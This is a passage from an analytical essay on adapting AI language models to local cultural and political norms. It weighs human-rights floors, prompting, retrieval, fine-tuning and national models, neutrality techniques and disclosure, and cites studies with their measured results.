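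Suppose a developer had asked these men what Saudi society expects and trained a model on the replies. The model would have discouraged women from working by citing a majority view that didn't exist. It would also have made the mistake harder to correct, because its users would have heard the supposed norm repeated. Asking the men for their own opinions would have avoided this. But a woman about to meet her husband's relatives may need to know what they will expect of her, even if nobody there privately agrees with it. Whether a model should draw on private opinions or perceived expectations therefore depends on what the user is asking for.

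Developers who use a model to simulate local people instead of surveying them are likely to get the perceived norm. In nearly every society that Yao and colleagues studied, simulated people matched what participants thought their community expected better than what participants themselves endorsed. The simulations also matched adults under 45 better than older adults, and in Singapore they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

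Developers also learn little about people's values from the ratings of competing answers they use in post-training. Yao and colleagues examined an existing collection of conversations on value-laden or controversial subjects in which users had explained their preferences. Only 11.4 per cent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7 per cent mentioned helpfulness. A company that hired many Emirati raters could therefore learn mostly which answers they found useful.

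### A human-rights floor

If a government can define the local norms, it can define them to suit itself. The usual safeguard is a minimum standard that every adaptation must meet. Zaghouani supports one, writing that being faithful to a culture doesn't require endorsing all of its dominant norms, and that adaptation should stay within "outer normative boundaries independent of any single political tradition". His examples are protections for vulnerable groups and prohibitions on incitement. OpenAI also has a minimum standard. Its *Model Spec* (2025), the public document on how its models should behave, calls human safety and human rights "paramount".

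Critics can object that a floor is one more foreign norm. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association warned the United Nations against writing a declaration of rights that reflected only the values of Western Europe and America. When the General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights a year later, 48 countries voted for it and eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia, which objected to the right to change one's religion. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. A floor in a company's rulebook has an even weaker claim to represent everyone, because no government or public voted on it.

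Asian governments raised a version of this objection in the 1990s. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, argued that Asian societies put order and the family ahead of individual liberty. In the Bangkok Declaration of 1993, governments from across the region accepted that human rights are universal but wanted them applied in ways that took account of national and regional differences. A few days earlier, more than a hundred Asian human rights groups had met in the same city and issued their own declaration, which rejected the use of culture to excuse violations. A developer looking for "the Asian view" at the time would have had to choose between the governments' position and that of the human rights groups.

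The Indian economist Amartya Sen replied to Lee in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997). He pointed out that Asia has most of the world's people and that its traditions contain nearly every political attitude. The emperor Ashoka had edicts in favour of religious tolerance carved in stone in the third century BC, while Kautilya, who advised Ashoka's grandfather, recommended ruthlessness. Confucius, whom defenders of Asian values often cited in favour of obedience, advised a follower to tell his prince the truth even if it offended him. Sen added that Western traditions also include plenty of authoritarians, and that governments aren't the only ones entitled to interpret their people's culture.

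An emperor's tolerance isn't a right his subjects can claim against him, so these examples don't show that ancient India had human rights. Sen didn't think ancient Europe had them in the modern sense either. His argument is strongest against the claim that liberty is alien to Asia, and the differences that Re3Culture reports within countries fit it. But it doesn't prove that the floor is local. If a tradition contains both Ashoka and Kautilya, someone still has to explain why a model should follow Ashoka.

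In *Morality* (1972), the British philosopher Bernard Williams identified a contradiction in a common kind of relativism. This view holds that "right" can only mean right for a particular society, and concludes that it is wrong for one society to interfere with another's values. But the conclusion uses "wrong" in a sense meant to bind every society, which the premise rules out. The same problem arises when a government says OpenAI should not apply outside standards, because the government is appealing to at least one standard that it expects a Californian company to respect.

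Williams's argument doesn't refute the anthropologists' complaint, though, because they can object to Western power without being relativists. They can argue that everyone deserves a say in the rules that apply to them, and that most of the world had too little say in these.

People might also accept the same floor for different reasons. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor suggested this in "Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights" (1999), citing Thai Buddhists who supported democracy and rights because they were committed to non-violence and believed each person was responsible for their own enlightenment. They didn't need the Western picture of an individual who owns rights. Yao and colleagues describe a small example, in which a participant in Singapore and another in China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The first cared about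 accuracy, and the second about public safety and social order. Such agreement can be fragile, since the two might disagree about an accurate report that caused a riot.

A government's own promises are another possible basis for a floor. The UAE hasn't ratified the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights, but it has ratified the Arab Charter on Human Rights, which gives every citizen the right to choose representatives in free and impartial elections. A developer could cite the charter as a regional reason to let a model present the petitioners' case fairly. The government could reply that its present arrangements already satisfy the charter, and no regional court can rule otherwise.

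Zaghouani means his boundaries to be independent of any one tradition, but in a note on ethics he concedes that his evaluation scheme assumes a commitment to inclusive participation and to people's ability to challenge decisions. He adds that these commitments "may need to be renegotiated" in political systems with fundamentally different assumptions about government. If a government that imprisons petitioners can renegotiate them, they will fail where people most need them. If it can't, Zaghouani has accepted that some outside norms should apply whatever the local authorities prefer, and he can't object to the unadapted model simply because it brings such norms with it.

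A narrow floor is easier to defend than a broad one. An Emirati official might ask a model to work out from old posts who else had supported the 2011 petition. Requiring the model to refuse would protect those people without imposing a view on how Emiratis should choose a parliament. If the floor also required the model to recommend full elections to every student who asked, an American company would be deciding that question for Emiratis, and even those who agreed with the petitioners could reasonably object.

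## What adaptation changes in practice

After someone decides whose norms a model should follow, an engineer still has to adapt the model to them, which is harder for some tasks than others. A council that wants its notices in Samoan mostly needs good translation. A ministry sorting claims about tino rangatiratanga also needs the model to recognise how people argue (Zaghouani's discourse level) and who they think holds authority (his ontology level).

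### Naming the country

Cultural prompting is the easiest method, since the engineer only adds a sentence such as "I am from Egypt" to the question. In the study by Tao's team, it brought models' answers closer to survey answers from many countries, but the effect depends a good deal on the wording.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey for 13 language-country pairs, such as Arabic in Jordan and French in Canada. They asked each question in plain English, in the local language without naming the country, and in three ways that named it. They measured how far each answer was from people's real answers, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the maximum distance). The table shows how much closer the answers to each version were than the answers to the plain English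 version, and how far off the answers to the last version still were.

| Model | Local language only | "I am from..." | Answer as if from there | Predict someone from there | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.283 |

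Changing only the language barely improved three models' answers and made Qwen's worse. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude. Claude gained little, partly because its English answers without adaptation were already closer to people's than GPT-5.4's or Gemini's. All four models ended up about equally far from people's answers.

The remaining distance overstates the mismatch between the models and the populations. The researchers collected only one answer for each combination of question, pair, prompt and model (101 × 13 × 4 × 4 = 21,008 answers), and one answer can't match a divided population. If half a country picks one end of a scale and half picks the other, every possible answer is 0.5 away.

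The results by topic are more worrying for political uses. GPT-5.4's gain on religion and science was 0.187, more than twice its average. Qwen's answers moved slightly away from people's views on democracy and on trust in institutions, even with the prediction prompt. GPT-5.4 also missed the unusually high trust in institutions that Chinese respondents report, though some may overstate their trust.

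Using a short prompt also means guessing what the user wants. The prediction prompt matches surveys best because it asks the model to estimate how people would answer them. An Egyptian who wants advice about a petition hasn't asked what a typical Egyptian would do, and she may be writing because she disagrees with her neighbours.

Naming the user's country in a prompt can make a model's answers more stereotyped. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 24 short stories, 30 times each, in several languages. When the prompt said where the user lived, the stories became more alike, and another model judged them more stereotypical. The change was clear for Google's Gemma models but tiny for GPT-4o.

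They also tried steering, which changes the model's internal activity instead of the prompt. They recorded the activity for questions that named a place and for the same questions without the name, then added the difference between the two averages while the model wrote. The stories stayed as varied as before and became less stereotypical. Steering needs access to the model's internals, which a ministry renting a commercial model doesn't have. The examples were also mostly names and cities, and nobody has yet shown that steering works for a concept like *demokaraasi*.

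Naming a country in the prompt rarely changes the concepts a model applies, as Barkin found when models defined *malu* correctly and then didn't use the definition. Detailed instructions can change them, as when the New Zealand ministry told its model to count accusations that the bill dishonoured te Tiriti as opposition. This took little more than the time to write and test the prompt.

### Giving the model local documents

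Retrieval software cuts documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It does the same with the user's question, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and puts them in the prompt. Retrieval helps most with facts a model has rarely seen. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) points out that facts about Latin America often appear too rarely in training text for a model to memorise them reliably.

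Giving a model access to web search works well on quiz questions. Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, tested a small Gemini model with questions about everyday life in ten countries. When asked for Ethiopia's most popular sports team, the model chose Real Madrid. With Google search, it correctly chose Coffee, short for the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club, and its score on questions about Ethiopia rose from 60.3 to 74.2 per cent.

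But search also made the model more likely to stereotype. When a question described someone only as "a fighter" and asked for their nationality, the right answer was that it couldn't be determined. With search, the model more often picked the nationality that fitted the stereotype. Web pages repeat stereotypes, which the model may have treated as evidence.

The researchers also had nine people from each country rate stories set there. Neither search nor a purpose-built collection of cultural facts raised the ratings. Search sometimes led the model to summarise a story instead of telling one, which lowered its score. Retrieval improved the model's knowledge of a country but didn't make it write more like someone who lived there.

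A good explanation of tino rangatiratanga could still give a model the concepts it needs to interpret a submission, if the search software finds it. But a submitter who writes "you cannot decide this without us" uses none of the expected words, so the search might return a guide to public consultation instead.

Someone also has to choose the documents. The United States was the subject of about a fifth of the entries in one of the cultural collections that Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used, and a quarter of those in another. Poulenard and colleagues tested an alternative called a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things. A political knowledge graph would be close to a written ontology, because its builder would have to record whether a hapū is a "stakeholder" or a "Treaty partner". The graph that Poulenard and colleagues tested came automatically from Wikipedia,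 so Wikipedia's editors had in effect already made such choices.

The software is fairly cheap to run, and most of the cost lies in collecting documents and keeping them up to date.

### Training on survey answers and local examples

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on prompts paired with the answers developers want. To save money, developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers.

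Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, used LoRA to correct a Polish model, Bielik, for the groups of people whose answers it matched worst. They had Bielik play 63 kinds of person from China, Slovakia and the United States and rate how important God is from 1 to 10. The five groups it matched worst were all American, including men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. They then trained Bielik on those groups' most common answers to 236 other survey questions, none about religion. Training on these 1,180 examples took less than 14 minutes on one processor.

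Bielik's answers about God then moved closer to those of all five groups, by 16.8 per cent on average. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that the model had learned something general about how these Americans answer. Their other results suggest a simpler explanation, that the training raised Bielik's answers for everybody. That would reduce the mismatch with Americans, 39 per cent of whom answer 10, but increase it with Chinese people, about half of whom answer 1. The mismatch for Chinese people did grow, by 50 per cent on average, and it more than tripled for elderly Chinese men with little schooling. After the training, the five worst matches were all Chinese groups.

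The same method made a small Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, worse for four of the five Chinese groups it was supposed to help. All of these results come from one survey question, so the percentages are little evidence of political opinions. But a correction for one group can clearly make the answers for another worse, and most of that damage didn't show in the average across all groups.

Survey answers are also poor material for the deeper levels. They contain no arguments, so a model can't learn from them how people argue. Surveys also fix the concepts in advance, so a Senegalese who rates the importance of *demokaraasi* at 10 and a Swede who rates democracy at 10 look identical in the training data, even if they mean different things.

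Written local examples could work better. If Māori readers labelled 500 past submissions and explained their labels, the examples would show how a hapū asserts its authority. At five minutes per submission, this would take one reader about 42 hours. The choice of readers would then affect the model more than any technical setting, but people using the model couldn't see who the readers were.

### Training on local people's preferences

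A developer can also repeat the rating stage of post-training with local people choosing between pairs of answers. This works fairly well at the discourse level, because a Thai rater can recognise that a reply is rude without being able to state the rule it breaks. It corrects problems at the level of ontology only when raters notice that an answer relies on the wrong concept, which is hard if the answer is fluent and polite.

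There is little evidence about how well this works with local raters. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an experiment by Yuu Jinnai in which a model trained on English data reflecting Japanese moral norms did better than one trained on Japanese data reflecting Western norms. This suggests that the judgements matter more than the language they are written in. But the Re3Culture team's findings suggest that even local raters may mostly reward helpfulness.

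The developer also has to decide what to do when raters disagree. If 60% of Thais prefer one answer, a model that always gives its most likely answer may give that one to everybody. Ten thousand comparisons at three minutes each would take 500 hours of raters' time, or 1,500 hours if three people judged each pair.

### Building a national model

A government that wants more control can have its own model built. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, set out the options for governments, from renting a commercial model to training one from nothing. In between, a government can add its own documents to a purchased model or continue training somebody else's. Some of the authors helped to build Singapore's SEA-LION and Switzerland's Apertus, and they report how much computing each took. The training costs they list for two other models come to about $2 per processor hour,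 which gives a rough price:

| Model | Method | Processor hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION, 9 billion parameters | Further training of Google's Gemma | 1,350 | $2,700 |
| SEA-LION, 70 billion parameters | Further training of Meta's Llama | 76,160 | about $150,000 |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | Training from nothing | about 6 million | about $12 million |

These prices leave out staff, data and failed attempts. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that a whole project uses between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing as its final run. Spending more doesn't guarantee a usable product. New York City spent over $600,000 on a legal chatbot, then shut it down because its advice was unreliable.

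In principle, pretraining can reach all three levels, because the training text shows people using their own concepts in context. The difficulty is getting enough local text. SEA-LION's developers added about 200 billion tokens (pieces of words) to a model that Meta had trained on more than 15 trillion. The new text was little more than 1 per cent of the total, though it probably had a larger effect than that share suggests because it came last. Training from scratch avoids this imbalance only if a country has enough text of its own, and the text that is legally available may be mostly official.

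Lu and colleagues write that owning a model lets an institution keep its values consistent with local culture and national norms. Ownership gives the institution more power to try, but doesn't guarantee that the model will be closer to the country. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this. Ten models answered multiple-choice questions about six countries, drawn from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the homegrown models, with two American models for comparison.

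| Questions about | Homegrown model | Its score | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Qwen2-72B | 85.3 | 45.9 | 81.7 |
| France | Mistral-123B | 95.2 | 81.9 | 98.1 |
| South Korea | HyperClovaX | 71.7 | 37.9 | 87.6 |
| Thailand | Typhoon 8B | 45.8 | 47.1 | 72.7 |
| Norway | Nordic 8B | 61.4 | 62.4 | 95.1 |

GPT-4o knew more about South Korea, Thailand and Norway than the models made for those countries or regions. It is probably much larger than Typhoon and the Nordic model, so that comparison isn't quite fair to them. The comparison with Llama is fairer, because developers made both by training Llama 3 8B further. After all that work, Typhoon scored slightly lower on Thailand than the model it came from, and the Nordic model did no better on Norway. (A Swedish institute built the Nordic model, so Norway wasn't quite its home ground.)

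Native speakers also rated the models' answers about local customs from 1 to 5. Typhoon's Thai was much more fluent than Llama's (3.0 against 1.0), but its answers fitted Thai norms slightly less well (3.0 against 3.5). Adaptation seems to have improved the model's Thai but not its fit with Thai norms. However, the study had only 15 raters for six languages, so a half-point difference is very weak evidence.

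Homegrown models sometimes did well. Qwen beat GPT-4o on China, and HyperClovaX beat every model except GPT-4o on South Korea. Raters also thought HyperClovaX's continuations of a Korean novel fitted the culture better than GPT-4o's (4.7 against 4.3). All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and a citizenship test measures what a state wants newcomers to know rather than how its citizens argue.

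Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three small regional models, for Arabic, Russian and Hindi, and none gained as much from the prediction prompt as GPT-5.4 or Gemini. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their score measures how far a prompt moves a model from its own plain English answers. A Hindi model that already answered like an Indian would gain almost nothing.

Countries also build models for reasons unrelated to cultural fit. Apertus began because Switzerland had a new supercomputer, and the model's developers wanted to show that an open model could respect the rights of the people whose data it used. SEA-LION's developers wanted to learn how to train models and to serve languages that other models handled badly, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese. A model that writes decent Khmer is a real gain for Khmer speakers, but neither project has to match anyone's political norms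 to succeed.

### One answer for a whole country

Adaptation can bring a model closer to a country's typical answer while losing most of the disagreement within that country. Suppose 60 people in 100 oppose a tax and 40 support it. A model that has to predict each person's answer, with no other information about them, will be right most often if it answers "oppose" every time. It is then right 60 per cent of the time, but none of its answers show support for the tax.

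Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured this loss with a simple ratio:

σ_r = spread of the model's answers / spread of people's answers

Ziaei had models answer survey questions in the role of real respondents from 12 countries, and compared the standard deviation of the models' answers with that of people's answers. A ratio of 1 means the two vary equally. Llama before post-training had a ratio of 1.22, so its answers were slightly too varied, while a version with ordinary instruction tuning had 0.59. Ziaei then trained a later version of that model on people's survey answers, treating them as preferences. It became the most accurate of all the models, at 57.9 per cent, but its ratio fell to 0.50.

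The loss varied widely by country. The ratio was between 0.70 and 0.87 for five Western countries but only 0.11 for Nigeria, where the model gave its 660 simulated people almost the same answers. Some loss is unavoidable, because two people with the same age, faith and outlook can still disagree. Ziaei estimates that a perfect guesser with the same information would have a ratio of about 0.31 on average. The model's ratios for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya were below that, so it missed differences that the descriptions supported.

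One question asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The model answered 1 for all 1,544 people, while Kenyans averaged 3.44. Few people would want a chatbot to tell a Kenyan husband that beating his wife is ever justified. But a ministry that used the model to find out what Kenyans think would wrongly conclude that the country had no problem with attitudes to domestic violence. Giving good advice and describing public opinion accurately can require different answers, so "aligned with Kenya" does not fully describe what a developer should aim for.

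Training can also erase differences between countries. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six small models on survey answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, China and New Zealand. All six came closer to real people's answers. But on a measure of how much answers differed between countries, where 0 means no difference, real people scored 37.9, the original models between 17.5 and 31.2, and the fine-tuned models between 0.5 and 10.6. The fine-tuned models gave nearly the same answers for every country, usually the most popular ones overall.

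Matching the majority is therefore a poor test of whether an adaptation worked. *Whose Norms?* (2026) similarly found that a model can pick the option most people chose and still be wrong about how many chose it.

### Better at the survey, no better at the job

A ministry wants a model that can sort letters or draft replies, and training on survey answers often doesn't help with this work. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) used survey answers to train a separate version of Llama for each of ten cultures, then had each version judge whether local texts were offensive, a task similar to sorting sermons from threats.

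The versions built on the ordinary chat model got slightly worse on average, from 30.0 to 28.0 on a scale where 100 is perfect. In Spanish, the score fell from 39.1 to 25.9. The versions built on the raw model improved, from 23.8 to 27.2, but partly because they gave fewer unusable replies. There was no pattern of the Korean version being the best judge of Korean texts, the Turkish version of Turkish texts, and so on, as there should have been if the training had taught them culture. The training also lowered the chat model's average score on a test of general knowledge.

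Adding short stories about acceptable behaviour in each country worked much better for Llama, raising its score from 29.6 to 40.9 in a second comparison. It made almost no difference to Qwen. The stories may have helped Llama because they show a norm in use, but the effect depends too much on the model to be reliable.

A model can also answer questions about a society correctly but misrepresent it in other writing. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) found that models reproduced each country's gender patterns when asked directly, but used too many male protagonists when writing media in local languages, such as Hausa in Nigeria. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* warns that moving a model closer to a country on a map of survey values does not necessarily improve its policy analysis.

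### Local in name only

An adaptation is merely nominal if it doesn't change how the model does the work people use it for. One sign is that swapping the country's name hardly changes the answers, as with the models trained on 14 countries at once. Another is that the adapted model does no better on local material than the model it came from, as happened with Typhoon on the Thai exams. A model can show either sign even if it carries a national flag, comes from a local company and writes with fluent grammar.

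Less obviously, a model can match a country's average and still fail the people who differ from it. For example, a "New Zealand" model might answer as most New Zealanders would but still classify a hapū's claim as consultation feedback. Adaptation would then have made the model no less foreign to the hapū, even if it suited the majority.

By this standard, the New Zealand ministry's prompt was more local than some national models, because its rules about te Tiriti and two local academics probably changed how the model sorted actual letters.

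## Options between a silent default and a local version

New Zealand's ministry could have left its model unchanged and warned submitters that a language model would sort their letters and might misread arguments about te Tiriti. The default would then have remained, but not silently. Zaghouani's fourth premise, that explicit adaptation is the only alternative to an implicit default, leaves out this option because it merges the decision whether to change a model for a place with the decision whether to tell people what the model does.

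| | People know what the model does | People don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | A default with a published warning | The silent default |
| Adapted | Local rules that anyone can read | A government line that nobody publishes |

Other options therefore exist, but they may not be any better than the two Zaghouani offers.

### Eight techniques

Fisher and colleagues think full neutrality is impossible, but they describe eight techniques for getting closer to it. Four apply to a single answer, three to all of one system's answers, and one to all the systems people use.

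| Technique | What happens | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model gives no answer | M(x) = ∅ |
| Avoidance | The model offers something related, at least a distance k from the direct answer y* | dist(M(x), y*) > k |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all m reasonable views | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} |
| Output transparency | The model gives an answer with bias i and describes the bias | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} |
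| Uniform neutrality | The answer stays about the same when background information changes from K to L | M(x ∣ K) ≈ M(x ∣ L) |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user with bias j gets a model with the same bias | for every user Uⱼ, use Mⱼ |
| System transparency | The developer publishes a description of the model's bias | Mᵢ with B(i) |
| Neutrality through diversity | The models people use differ by more than a threshold k | Var(M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k |

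Some of these definitions are loose. A soup recipe given in reply to a question about school budgets would count as avoidance because it is so different from a direct answer. Two models that each repeat a different dictator's speeches could pass the diversity test.

Fisher and colleagues rate the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and how much control users keep. None does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on user control, while reflective neutrality gives users control but fails on safety and fairness.

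### Treating users alike or matching them

Suppose a person in Bangkok and a person in Stockholm both ask a model whether Thais should be free to criticise their king. The model counts as uniformly neutral if it gives both the same balanced essay, but also if it tells both that the king is beyond criticism. The definition requires only consistency, and Fisher and colleagues accept that a consistent model can still give biased answers.

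Some questions also need different answers in different places. An American who asks how to register to vote needs her state's procedure, while a Swede needs to know that the authorities register her automatically. Treating them alike means applying the same rule to their different circumstances, so someone has to decide which circumstances count. The location of a polling place clearly counts, but it is much less clear whether a law against insulting the king should change an answer about him.

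Reflective neutrality takes its name from therapists who repeat a patient's thought back without judging it. A model that takes this approach mirrors each user's politics, whether royalist or reformist. Fisher and colleagues warn that this may reinforce people's biases and reduce their contact with opposing views.

The developer also has to know what each user thinks. If it guesses from the user's country, it may give the Thai reformer a royalist model. A national version works in much the same way, because it treats everyone in a country alike. It satisfies the definition of reflective neutrality only if everyone in the country shares the same bias, which is very unlikely given the differences within countries that Yao and colleagues found.

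In the New Zealand consultation, the model's user was the ministry promoting the bill. A model that reflected its user's bias would have interpreted 22,821 letters from the ministry's point of view.

### One standard for the whole world

In its February 2026 localisation policy, OpenAI mostly keeps answers uniform, letting language and tone vary but not the substance or balance of facts. The company is testing a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that uses the local curriculum and teaching methods. When the law requires it to omit information, OpenAI promises to tell the user in each answer what kind is missing and why. It also promises to mark anything it adds.

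A single worldwide standard is also a political position, namely that the facts about a coup deserve the same weight in Bangkok as in Stockholm, whatever Thai officials or most Thais would prefer. This position has considerable advantages, since a government can't order a more flattering history for its citizens, and a reader who sees a notice about missing information can look elsewhere. But a Californian company decides what counts as balance, and disclosing the rule doesn't give Thais any say in it.

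OpenAI's distinction between tone and substance doesn't fit Zaghouani's three levels neatly. It allows translation and much discourse-level adaptation, but it is unclear whether it allows adaptation of ontology. If a local version treats tino rangatiratanga as a claim to authority and the global one treats it as a request for consultation, both may be factually accurate and still differ on which facts matter. Tone can also be political in Thai, which has a special royal vocabulary.

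The promise to mark changes also makes the global version the baseline. A paragraph about the Treaty that appears only in the New Zealand version would carry a label, but nobody would label its omission from the global version, which no law required. Sunstein similarly accused the *Lochner* judges of treating the status quo as a neutral baseline. OpenAI could avoid this by describing the default's slant as well.

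The policy's promises about facts and notices cover products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI encouraged businesses building on its models to follow the equivalent principles but didn't require it. Its limits on localisation also had an exception for legal compliance. OpenAI added that people can always use its consumer products instead, but that doesn't much help someone who has to file a land claim through a ministry's portal.

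OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026 but seems to have kept these terms. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds no change in the "red line" principles, which included these terms. According to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026), the model should still approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer one from what they seem to want to hear.

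This is uniform neutrality by default and reflective neutrality on request, as Fisher and colleagues use those terms. A Thai user who asks for the royalist case gets it, but one who only writes in Thai should get the same balance of facts as a Swedish user. This seems a good rule for a chatbot, because it lets people choose a viewpoint without assigning them one by nationality. But developers can also request a viewpoint, so a ministry could request its own for everyone who uses its service.

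The new Spec also adds a default of following relevant social norms, which could conflict with objectivity when someone asks about the king. The rules describe an aim, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

Anthropic's standard depends more on how people see its model. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have, says Claude should be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum" (quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*). Without "rightly", the loudest complainers could set the standard. But Thailand's political spectrum differs from America's, and in Turkmenistan someone would have to decide whether the spectrum includes exiles.

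So far, Anthropic's public work on even-handedness has mostly concerned American politics. The company described that work in November 2025, while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* interprets the effort as bringing Claude into line with American political demands. A model that treats Democrats and Republicans equally can still treat critics differently depending on their country. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 per cent in Anthropic's own test of even-handedness, but in the Oversight Board's study it wrote every flyer against King Charles and none against the king of Thailand.

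Rules about political opinions also apply to only a small share of political conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75 per cent of American conversations in the Claude app touched on politics, policy or social issues, but users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01 per cent. There were about 575 broadly political conversations for every such request, and in those the choice of facts and concepts probably mattered more than any opinion.

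### Asking where the user is

Wang and Suresh's models mostly picked the wrong country because they lacked information, so a chatbot could ask the nurse in Auckland which country's overtime law she needed. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's new Spec tells the model to ask for clarification when needed and, if a request is ambiguous, to cover the possibilities where it can.

Asking every user which country they mean takes time. Suppose 100 people type the same phrase, 90 of them in the United States. If each takes 10 seconds to answer the question, that adds up to 1,000 seconds. If the model assumes US law instead, the other ten people get the wrong country's law and each spend a minute rephrasing, or 600 seconds in total. A company that minimises total time won't ask, and people outside the United States will keep having to rephrase. If a wrong answer takes each of them ten minutes to correct,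 the total rises to 6,000 seconds and asking is clearly worthwhile. The company still has to decide how much it will inconvenience the majority to help the minority.

A model that asks for context also needs a suitable question. Asking which country the user means works for overtime law, but a hapū member who answers "New Zealand" hasn't said whether she wants the Crown's account of the Treaty of Waitangi or her own people's. Naming a country can also make some models' answers more stereotyped.

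When someone is using a chatbot, asking which place she means is a legitimate solution. The question shows her that the answer depends on the place, and she can change her reply to compare answers. But asking doesn't work when a model is handling a letter that someone mailed to a ministry weeks earlier, because the writer isn't there to reply.

### Stating what the answer assumes

A statement of scope is a shorter version of the same idea. The chatbot could give the American rule and add that it applies only in the United States. The nurse would then know to ask again, though the developer would still have decided which country's law comes first. A ministry could print on its summary that the model sorted letters only by support for the bill and didn't record claims about authority.

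Disclosing the political concepts an answer assumes is much harder than disclosing the country it assumes. Someone has to notice that the answer assumes a government side and an opposition before anyone can write a warning about it. Asking the model to examine its own answer may not help, since Fisher and colleagues warn that this could amplify a bias. They also knew of no classifier designed to measure political bias when they wrote.

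Fisher and colleagues also propose a "political nutrition label" for whole systems, with versions for different countries and languages. Their example for the United States places the system on left-to-right scales. A Thai label would presumably need a scale for the monarchy and a New Zealand one for the Treaty of Waitangi, so whoever designs the label decides which disagreements count as political. Governments could make labels compulsory, but a ruling party might then demand a score for how much the model supports its leader. Civil society groups would be more independent, but they have less money and could not force companies to take part.

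Anthropic similarly argues that publishing Claude's constitution lets people make informed choices, which is true if they can choose another model. But Pourdavood points out in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* that particular people write a constitution, so even a published one may reflect their culture. Disclosure lets outsiders identify and criticise the writers' choices, but the writers don't have to act on the criticism.

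### Several views, or two versions

A chatbot could give the Emirati student both the government's case and the petitioners'. It would still have to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and Fisher and colleagues note that Rawls deliberately left "reasonable" vague.

Their own tests show how political that decision can be. They turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 48 opinion questions and judged that a model should answer them directly, without presenting opposing sides. GPT-4o nevertheless set out several views on 35 per cent of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 69 per cent and DeepSeek's R1 on 77 per cent. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own, and human checks of a small sample reached only 75 per cent agreement. When a model is asked about the right to change one's religion, which Saudi Arabia opposed,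 it presents the right as settled if it answers directly and as open to debate if it lists several views.

If a model explains why it included some views and left out others, the student can dispute its reasons. It should also point out when the evidence for one view is much weaker, because equal space can make a bad argument look respectable.

A model can present several views even when sorting letters, because a database can store more than one label for each letter. The ministry could record that a submission opposes the bill and, separately, that it claims authority under te Tiriti. An official could then count the letters by either label, without needing the model to decide which mattered more.

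Offering global and local versions side by side lets people see what the adaptation changed. OpenAI reportedly planned to keep the global ChatGPT available in the UAE alongside a version for the government. Someone still has to choose the default, which matters because many people never change it. A government that dislikes the global version may also be able to block it, leaving people without a choice. Publishing the differences between the versions would help, but it would not reveal the assumptions they share.

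A ministry could run both versions and have staff read the letters for which the results differ. If the results differed for 3 per cent of New Zealand's submissions, that would be about 685 letters, fewer than the 939 that staff read anyway. This method would still miss letters that both versions misread in the same way.

### Letting local people write the rules

A developer can also adapt a model by asking the people it affects to write its principles, instead of leaving the content to a company or a government. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic then trained a model on the results. About half of the ideas overlapped with the company's own rules at the time.

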